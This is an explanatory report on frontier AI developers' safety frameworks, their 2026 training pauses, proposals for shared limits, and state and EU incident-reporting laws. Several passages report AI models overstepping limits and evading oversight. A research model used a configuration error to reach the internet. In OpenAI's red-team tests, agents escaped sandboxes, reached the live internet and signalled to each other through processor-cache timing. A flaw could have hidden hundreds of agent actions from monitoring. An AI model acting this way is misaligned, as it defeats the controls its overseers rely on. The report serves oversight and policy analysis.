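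*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that under the 2025 version of Google's framework, a response plan also needed approval from a governance body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. In that version, Google warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This clause was looser than OpenAI's because Google didn't say what it would have to confirm or disclose before using it.

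The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework gives the simplest instructions. If a model would significantly help bring about one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, its risk level is "high". Meta will not release it, and will limit access to the core research team, until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a scenario, the level is "critical", and Meta will stop development.

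These consequences are clear, but the word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to meet. A model that made an attack much easier would not be critical if some other tool could enable the same attack. Competitors' models can therefore affect whether Meta's model counts as critical, even without a separate marginal-risk clause.

### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work at least seven times between August and November 2026.

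| Date | Company | What it held back | For how long | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls | No end date given | Arguably |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | No clear rule |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Arguably |
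| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | No |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | No clear rule |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in November | Probably |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No |

The August 7 halt came closest to the Critical rule, but OpenAI acted before the framework clearly required it to. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and the framework has no rule for treating an unconfirmed level as confirmed.

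A broader training pause followed, which iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* linked to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI suspended deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* dates the restart of that run to August 28, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. By then OpenAI presumably thought its safeguards were good enough for that level, but the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

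Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at about the same time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, reports that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks from which models learn, for several weeks. It had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. In Version 3.0 and its revisions, Anthropic promises a delay only for a highly capable model, and it had not yet declared that threshold met.

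OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Some passed messages to each other by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

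OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and announced the restart on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It now trains its frontier models in an "offline world" of stored web pages. The internet ban will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget noted that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review did not assess the October restart, and nobody outside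 the company had to approve it. OpenAI had also published no standard in advance for judging the restart, so the eleven days might mean that it worked fast or that it set a low bar.

No clear rule required this pause. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models with Critical capability, and OpenAI did not say that the model involved had reached that level. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models already deployed outside the company. It also covers some internal deployments because models might circumvent oversight, but a model still in training fits neither category well.

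OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to connect to a rule. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halted rollout to September 28 and attributes it to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The model was presumably at least High in cybersecurity, like its predecessor. If so, and if OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient, the framework forbade deployment. OpenAI referred only to its standards in general, so the public can't tell whether the rule or the researchers' concerns determined the decision.

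Anthropic's delay on November 30 was the most openly voluntary of the seven. Mathur reported that the company had postponed the start of pre-training from November to January to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

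Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading companies are a few months apart. But the delay applied to pre-training, so Anthropic could apparently continue to improve the models it already had. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, although the delay could grow longer. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That sounds stronger than the written policy, but a chief executive's essay doesn't bind the company in the same way, and Amodei named no evidence that would change his mind.

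Both companies therefore did more in these months than their frameworks clearly required, and some of it was expensive. The frameworks also leave them free to end a pause when they like. OpenAI restarted in October and Anthropic plans to restart in January. In both cases, the company itself sets the standard for restarting and decides whether it has been met.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases for frontier training runs could make decisions less improvised when safeguards are not ready. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used safety cases before.

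A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company while it is learning. The developer could support this by showing that the model is unlikely to escape its restricted environment, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could shut it down in time. Each of these claims needs its own tests, so an unready safeguard would show up as one without good evidence.

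A safety case is harder to make for training than for deployment because the model changes during training. Evidence from the first week may have little bearing on the model in the sixth. A useful case would therefore need points at which the developer rechecks its assumptions, and a rule that training stops if one of them fails.

The parts of the argument can also fail together. Suppose the chance that a model escapes during a run is 1 in 1,000, and monitors miss 1 in 50 escapes. If the two failures were independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape would be 1 in 50,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors missed half of such escapes, the chance would be 1 in 2,000, or 25 times as high. The flaw that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, is a reason to take the higher figure seriously.

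By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. For a safety case to work as a halt rule, OpenAI would still have to specify who can reject one and whether training stops in the meantime.

### A proposal for shared limits

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each successive capability threshold. The post built on a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

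OpenAI gave a reason similar to Anthropic's collective-action argument. It wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing what other companies did. OpenAI's *AI policy window* also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, starting with a voluntary effort that doesn't wait for governments.

At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. To decide when a model has reached the threshold, it suggests using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next piece of a text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower figure. In general,

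perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct pieces)

The measure is attractive because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Pachocki himself acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that developers cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a whole text the same probability, 1 in 2^4000. If the first model's developer cuts the text into 1,000 pieces, the model's perplexity is 2^4, or 16. If the second model's developer cuts it into 2,000, the model's perplexity is 2^2, or 4. The second model would look far better, although both predict the text equally well. Measuring per character on a shared test text would solve this particular problem.

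Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit, so the other evaluations would matter a lot. OpenAI published its perplexity figures over time as a first step, but they come from its internal code, and InfoCom noted that outsiders can't verify them.

If companies solved these problems, a shared standard would make some of their existing promises more useful. Anthropic's duty to delay depends partly on whether its competitors have strong safety arguments, and a shared standard would make that easier to find out. OpenAI would have less reason to use its marginal-risk clause, because fewer rivals would release dangerous models without comparable safeguards.

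The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. In an essay published the same day, Amodei calls for a law that would let regulators block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk, with a qualified public agency setting the capability thresholds. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Like OpenAI, Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

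## Voluntary promises to inform governments

A government can respond to a dangerous model in ways its developer can't. If officials know in advance that a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, they can press hospitals to install patches before criminals get hold of the model or one like it. They can warn allied countries, and other developers whose models may soon reach the same level. They can also judge whether the developer's plan is good enough while there is still time to change it. Without advance knowledge of what a model can do, regulators would find it hard to apply the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026, which would let them block dangerous models.

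### The commitments and the order of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to share information about managing AI risks with governments, other companies, civil society and academics. This commitment did not specify which events required a company to share information, or how soon, so it was hard to break.

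The US government soon added a firmer rule, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30. It required companies to tell the federal government about any planned or current training run that would use more than 10^26 computing operations, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests.

A developer could work out whether the duty applied before training began. A common estimate for the size of a training run is

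operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion pieces it takes 1.2 × 10^26, and the company would have had to report. Nobody had to decide whether the model was dangerous, but a company with more efficient methods could train an equally dangerous model below the limit and report nothing.

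President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Some state and European laws now set reporting deadlines, but companies still decide much of what they tell governments before a release.

### Google DeepMind's conditional promise

Google's framework contains an explicit but heavily conditional promise to inform governments. If Google assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aim[s] to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this will make frontier AI safer.

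Google itself decides whether the model has reached the level. A model at an alert threshold or a tracked level doesn't count, and apparently one that Google is unsure about doesn't either. The risk must also be to "overall" public safety, which might exclude a model that helped thieves empty a single large bank.

Even when every condition is met, Google promises only to aim to share information. It chooses which authorities are appropriate, and they could be in the United States, in the country where an attack seems most likely, or in neither. Taken literally, the condition about making frontier AI safer would exclude a warning that led a health ministry to stock up on antiviral drugs, since the drugs would protect people without making any model safer. Google probably doesn't intend this, but the wording was just as narrow in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025),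 which gave the aim as "the development of safe AI".

Google says the information it shares with governments "may" include facts about the model, test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality. Google sets no deadline for sharing it.

The word "unmitigated" narrows the promise most. Google releases a model at a critical level only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable, so in Google's view a newly released model has no unmitigated risk to report. Before release, hardly anyone outside the company can misuse the model, and Google could reasonably say that the risk to the public isn't material yet. The promise therefore applies mainly to models whose safeguards fail after release, stolen models, and models that are dangerous while only Google's staff use them. In the first two cases, the danger already exists by the time the government hears of it.

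Suppose a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks and would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year without safeguards. Google's filters and monitoring prevent 95 percent of this:

$2 billion × (1 − 0.95) = $100 million

The internal reviewers find this acceptable, the model goes on sale, and Google has no reason under its framework to tell any government that the model reached the level. Three weeks later, somebody publishes a trick that defeats most of the filters, which now prevent only 40 percent of the harm:

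$2 billion × (1 − 0.4) = $1.2 billion

The risk is now unmitigated, and Google aims to share what it knows. Officials start preparing that day, but anyone with an account can already use the model. If Google had told them when the model reached the critical level, they would have had at least three more weeks to prepare.

Competitors' releases can narrow the promise further. When Google reviews the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can treat the added risk from its own model as low. Google might then not tell the government that a second model has reached the critical level, although two such models are presumably more dangerous than one.

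In Google's defence, if it sent a notice about every model that reached a critical level, some notices would be about models that people can use safely. Google is also free to disclose more than it promises, and it writes elsewhere in the framework that it may involve governments in its decisions "where appropriate".

### What other developers promise

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has no longer included a general promise to notify a government when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has a narrower plan for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. It would identify the most worrying ways an attack with such weapons could unfold, write recommendations for detecting and responding to one early, and share them with policymakers. Its notes on later revisions mention no change to this plan.

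The recommendations could be very useful to health officials, perhaps more useful than a test score. But Anthropic could share all of them without revealing that it had a model that could help with such an attack. The plan may not have taken effect yet, because Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was below the threshold.

Officials can also read Anthropic's public Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not promise any government the fuller version that its directors and trustees receive. Anthropic may remove passages from the public version that someone could use to cause harm. This is sensible for a document anyone can read, but a security agency may need those passages.

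OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises disclosures mainly to the public, and even its fast-track procedure includes no step for contacting officials. Unless OpenAI briefed governments privately before its August announcement about Astra, officials learned of the model's possible Critical capability at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who might want to steal the model.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which contain their most relevant shared promise. Signatories agreed to share details that were too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is broader than Google's promise because it doesn't depend on an unmitigated risk, but each company decides what is appropriate. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks listed nine common elements, and informing governments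 was not one of them. Some companies may promise it anyway, but it had evidently not become standard.

A company could also promise to alert the police if it learned of an imminent attack. Such a threat is easier to recognise than the crossing of a capability threshold, and few companies would hesitate to report it. But a warning about one plot comes too late for officials to patch software or improve disease surveillance. That work takes longer, and they can begin it only if they know what a model can do before anyone plans to misuse it.

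The table compares the company promises with the two federal arrangements of 2026.

| Source of the promise | Trigger | Who receives the information | Strength | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical level reached, with unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Appropriate" authorities | "Aim to" | None | May include model facts, test results and safeguard plans |
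| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Model can help create novel chemical or biological weapons | Policymakers | "Will" | None | Recommendations on detection and response |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Regular schedule | The public | "Will" | Every three to six months | Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Major deployment | The public | Promised | None | Information on test results |
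| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Details too sensitive to publish | Trusted actors, including home governments | "Should", "as appropriate" | None | More detailed safety information |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Model meets a classified cyber threshold | Federal government | Voluntary | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | The model itself |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment of frontier models | A committee of the company's board | Committed, but not legally binding | None | Reports on controls and audits |

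### Testing agreements

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies. In 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one became the AI Security Institute.

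Testing lets officials check for themselves what a model can do, rather than take the company's word for it as they must with a written notice. Government testers may find that a model has reached a threshold even if the company concluded that it hadn't. Google's promise wouldn't help in that situation, because it depends on Google's own assessment.

However, a right to test a model doesn't entitle an institute to hear what the company knows about it. If an institute spends its two weeks with a model testing whether it can help with cyberattacks, and the company's own staff discover during that time that the model is unusually good at designing toxins, the institute could finish its work without finding out. Access tied to a release also does little to inform governments about models that stay inside the company. An agreement would keep governments better informed if it required the company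 to hand over its own worrying results along with the model.

The people who test a model usually aren't the people who patch government computers or track outbreaks, so testers' findings have to be passed on before anyone can act on them. Strict confidentiality terms could prevent that.

### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration ended the compulsory reports and later created its own voluntary channel, after models with strong cybersecurity abilities appeared. In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

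On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

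The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

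This trigger is better than Google's in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do, as measured by the government, rather than on how well the developer thinks it has reduced the risk. The model in the earlier example could be covered however good its filters were.

Officials and companies disagreed about how long the access should last. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had a 90-day window and calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

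The time that defenders get before a public release is

lead time = days of government access + days when only trusted partners have the model

Suppose officials need 45 days to get a set of urgent patches onto most hospital computers, and the partners have exclusive access to the model for 20 days. A 90-day window would give a lead time of 110 days. A 30-day window would give 50 days, which is just enough, and a 14-day window would give 34, which is 11 too few. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving the government five days, and the lead time would then be only 25 days.

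The order has other gaps. Its threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order. The access is tied to a planned release, but a company might use a model internally for months without planning one. Developers can also decline to take part. The order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or approval, although Mondaq thinks the government intends to achieve a similar result through voluntary participation.

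Outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works, because the administration has kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days after the August 1 deadline that the framework had been finished on time, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a good case for classifying the benchmark, since a company that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of participating companies or the number of days they have agreed to.

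### The White House Accord

The administration's next agreement with the industry is less concerned with notifying the government. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

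The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems. Each company is to have an internal team check that the controls work and an independent outside auditor assess them. An independent committee of each company's board is to "oversee and receive reports" from these teams and auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

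Reports under the Accord go only as far as the company's board, so they give governments no information. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed, the company could comply with the Accord by telling its directors and fixing the problem, without informing any government.

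The Accord could still help governments indirectly. Google's framework does not require a serious disagreement about a model to reach Alphabet's board, but the new committee should make it more likely that the board hears of one. Directors who know about a problem can ask why nobody has told the authorities. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to agree on a common rule for notifying governments. Microsoft and Amazon, however, are not signatories.

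### Why companies avoid firmer promises

Companies have understandable reasons for their weak wording. A detailed report on a model's ability to attack power stations could help an attacker, and a leak from an agency could give away trade secrets. A company may also fear that, if the model later contributes to a disaster, the victims' lawyers will use the notice as evidence that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

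Legal liability is a weaker reason not to notify governments than it looks, because most of the evidence already exists. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on each model its framework covers, and a court could presumably order the company to produce it. Sending officials a summary creates another document, but it also shows that the company took the danger seriously enough to warn them.

Competition gives companies a better reason not to promise to warn governments. If only one developer warned the government, it might face questions, and perhaps a delay, that its rivals avoided by keeping quiet. A shared rule would solve much of this problem, which is one reason individual companies' frameworks are unlikely to contain strong promises.

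Companies may also distrust the government. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reports that shortly before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and a company in that position would be asked to give its strongest model to a government it was fighting in court. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting the partners, so a company would find it hard to show that the government had treated it unfairly.

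The NSA's role in the arrangement is a further difficulty because the agency spies on foreign systems as well as defending government ones, and it might prefer to leave unpatched some of the flaws that a new model finds. A civilian agency would be a more natural first recipient for a warning meant for defence.

It is often unclear whom a developer should notify. A model that can design a pathogen concerns health officials, intelligence agencies and vaccine makers in many countries. Google's phrase "appropriate government authorities" may be vague partly because Google doesn't know who they would be.

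### Proposals for disclosing dangerous capabilities

In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system to address this last problem. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that can help both attackers and defenders. A developer or other party that found such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, through voluntary or compulsory channels. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, who could analyse them and respond.

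The idea resembles a practice in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker in private and waits for a fix before publishing. The comparison is useful but limited, because a software flaw generally has an owner who can fix it, often within weeks. A model's skill at biology has no such fix, and if several companies are about to reach the same level, restricting one model delays the risk only briefly. Defenders may need months to improve disease surveillance or build up medical stocks. A report about a capability therefore has to come much earlier than one about a flaw, probably while the developer is still unsure what its model can do.

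The June order created part of such a system. It directed agencies to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. This gives companies an obvious place to report flaws that their models find. The clearinghouse's role under the order does not include receiving reports that a model has become dangerous. Adding that role would probably be easier than creating a new body, although biological risks would need different experts.

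A coordinator could also address some of the companies' other concerns. The first notice could give only the model, the threshold and the planned release date, which would limit the damage from a leak. Congress could protect companies that report in good faith, as it did in 2015 for the sharing of cyber threat information. The protection should cover reporting but not the decision to release the model, or companies could use a brief notice to escape responsibility for the consequences of the release.

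A company that sent a short notice would have to follow it with evidence fairly soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when they could demand verifiable evidence. The same applies to a company's assurance that its safeguards are adequate. If a notice worried officials, they could ask for the test results behind it or for access to the model.

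Without waiting for a new law, each company could promise to tell a named government office within three days whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even if it thinks its safeguards are adequate. The burden would be light because the first notice could be short. This promise would have applied each time Anthropic or OpenAI added safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Although Astra was an exception, the companies usually made these doubts public only around the time of release, when the chance to prepare had mostly gone.

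## Reporting deadlines set by law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require AI developers to make some reports to government, with deadlines as short as 24 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Under all of these rules, though, officials are much more likely to learn that a model has caused harm than that a developer has found a model capable of causing it.

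### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the 2023 executive order. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

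The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts later training towards the limit. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a model's first training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the law applies.

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

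### California

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Mayer Brown, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

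All three states recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, again leading to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth kind requires no harm, but as METR notes, it excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception.

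To count as "catastrophic," a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing, under an exception quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal. The office doesn't have to agree to the schedule.

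A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

The public will see little of the information reported to the state. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that the versions given to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

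### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

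Large developers must also send New York summaries of risk from internal use every three months, but New York's office must agree to any other schedule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident would break the law without facing them.

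An earlier version of the act was broader. It counted an event as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate's copy of that bill. A model that broke into another company's servers on its own might well have qualified, even if no one was hurt. The earlier version also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Legislators removed both provisions from the final act.

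The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires the developer to report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the penalties match New York's and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

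From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor read unredacted documents but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

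Auditors will check whether developers have followed their frameworks and submitted their summaries of risk from internal use. The audit does not cover the section on incident reports, although a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor might therefore find that a company has a good procedure for reporting incidents without checking whether it reported a particular incident on time.

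### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The law firm Freshfields notes that this duty is separate from the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The Act requires only that developers report without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the specific deadlines.

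The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the reporting deadline by type of harm. A developer has two days to report if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

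After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for them, according to the news service MLex (2025).

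Signatories also have to give the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. Before putting a model on the market, they must submit a Model Report describing the model, its risks and its safeguards (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The Code lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one immediately.

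Companies don't have to sign the Code. They can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission gained the power to request information or recall models only on August 2, 2026. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents, but it could dispute whether five days is the right deadline.

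| Law | Who reports incidents | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
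| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the threshold for being classed as large. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### A breach discovered on March 1, 2027

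Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer learns that criminals used its model to break into a hospital group. The model found the security flaws and wrote the attack software, while the criminals chose the target and directed each step. They copied patient records and caused $40 million in losses, but the wards kept running and nobody was hurt. The developer sells the model in the EU and in all three states and has signed the Code.

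The company must report to the AI Office by Saturday, March 6, so a careful company would file on Friday. It probably doesn't have to report to any of the states, because the losses are far below $1 billion and the criminals supervised the attack. Because of that supervision, the state laws might not apply even if the losses had been $1.5 billion.

If the model had instead carried out the whole attack without supervision and caused $1.5 billion in property damage, the incident would be critical in all three states. The table compares the two cases.

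| Due date | Report | What starts the clock | $40 million, directed by people | $1.5 billion, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 10 a.m. | Emergency notice under the state laws | Discovery of an imminent risk to life | No | Only if people are still in danger |
| Wednesday, March 3 | First EU report, if critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption | Awareness of the model's involvement | No | Only if that happened |
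| Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. | New York | Determination or reasonable belief | No | Yes |
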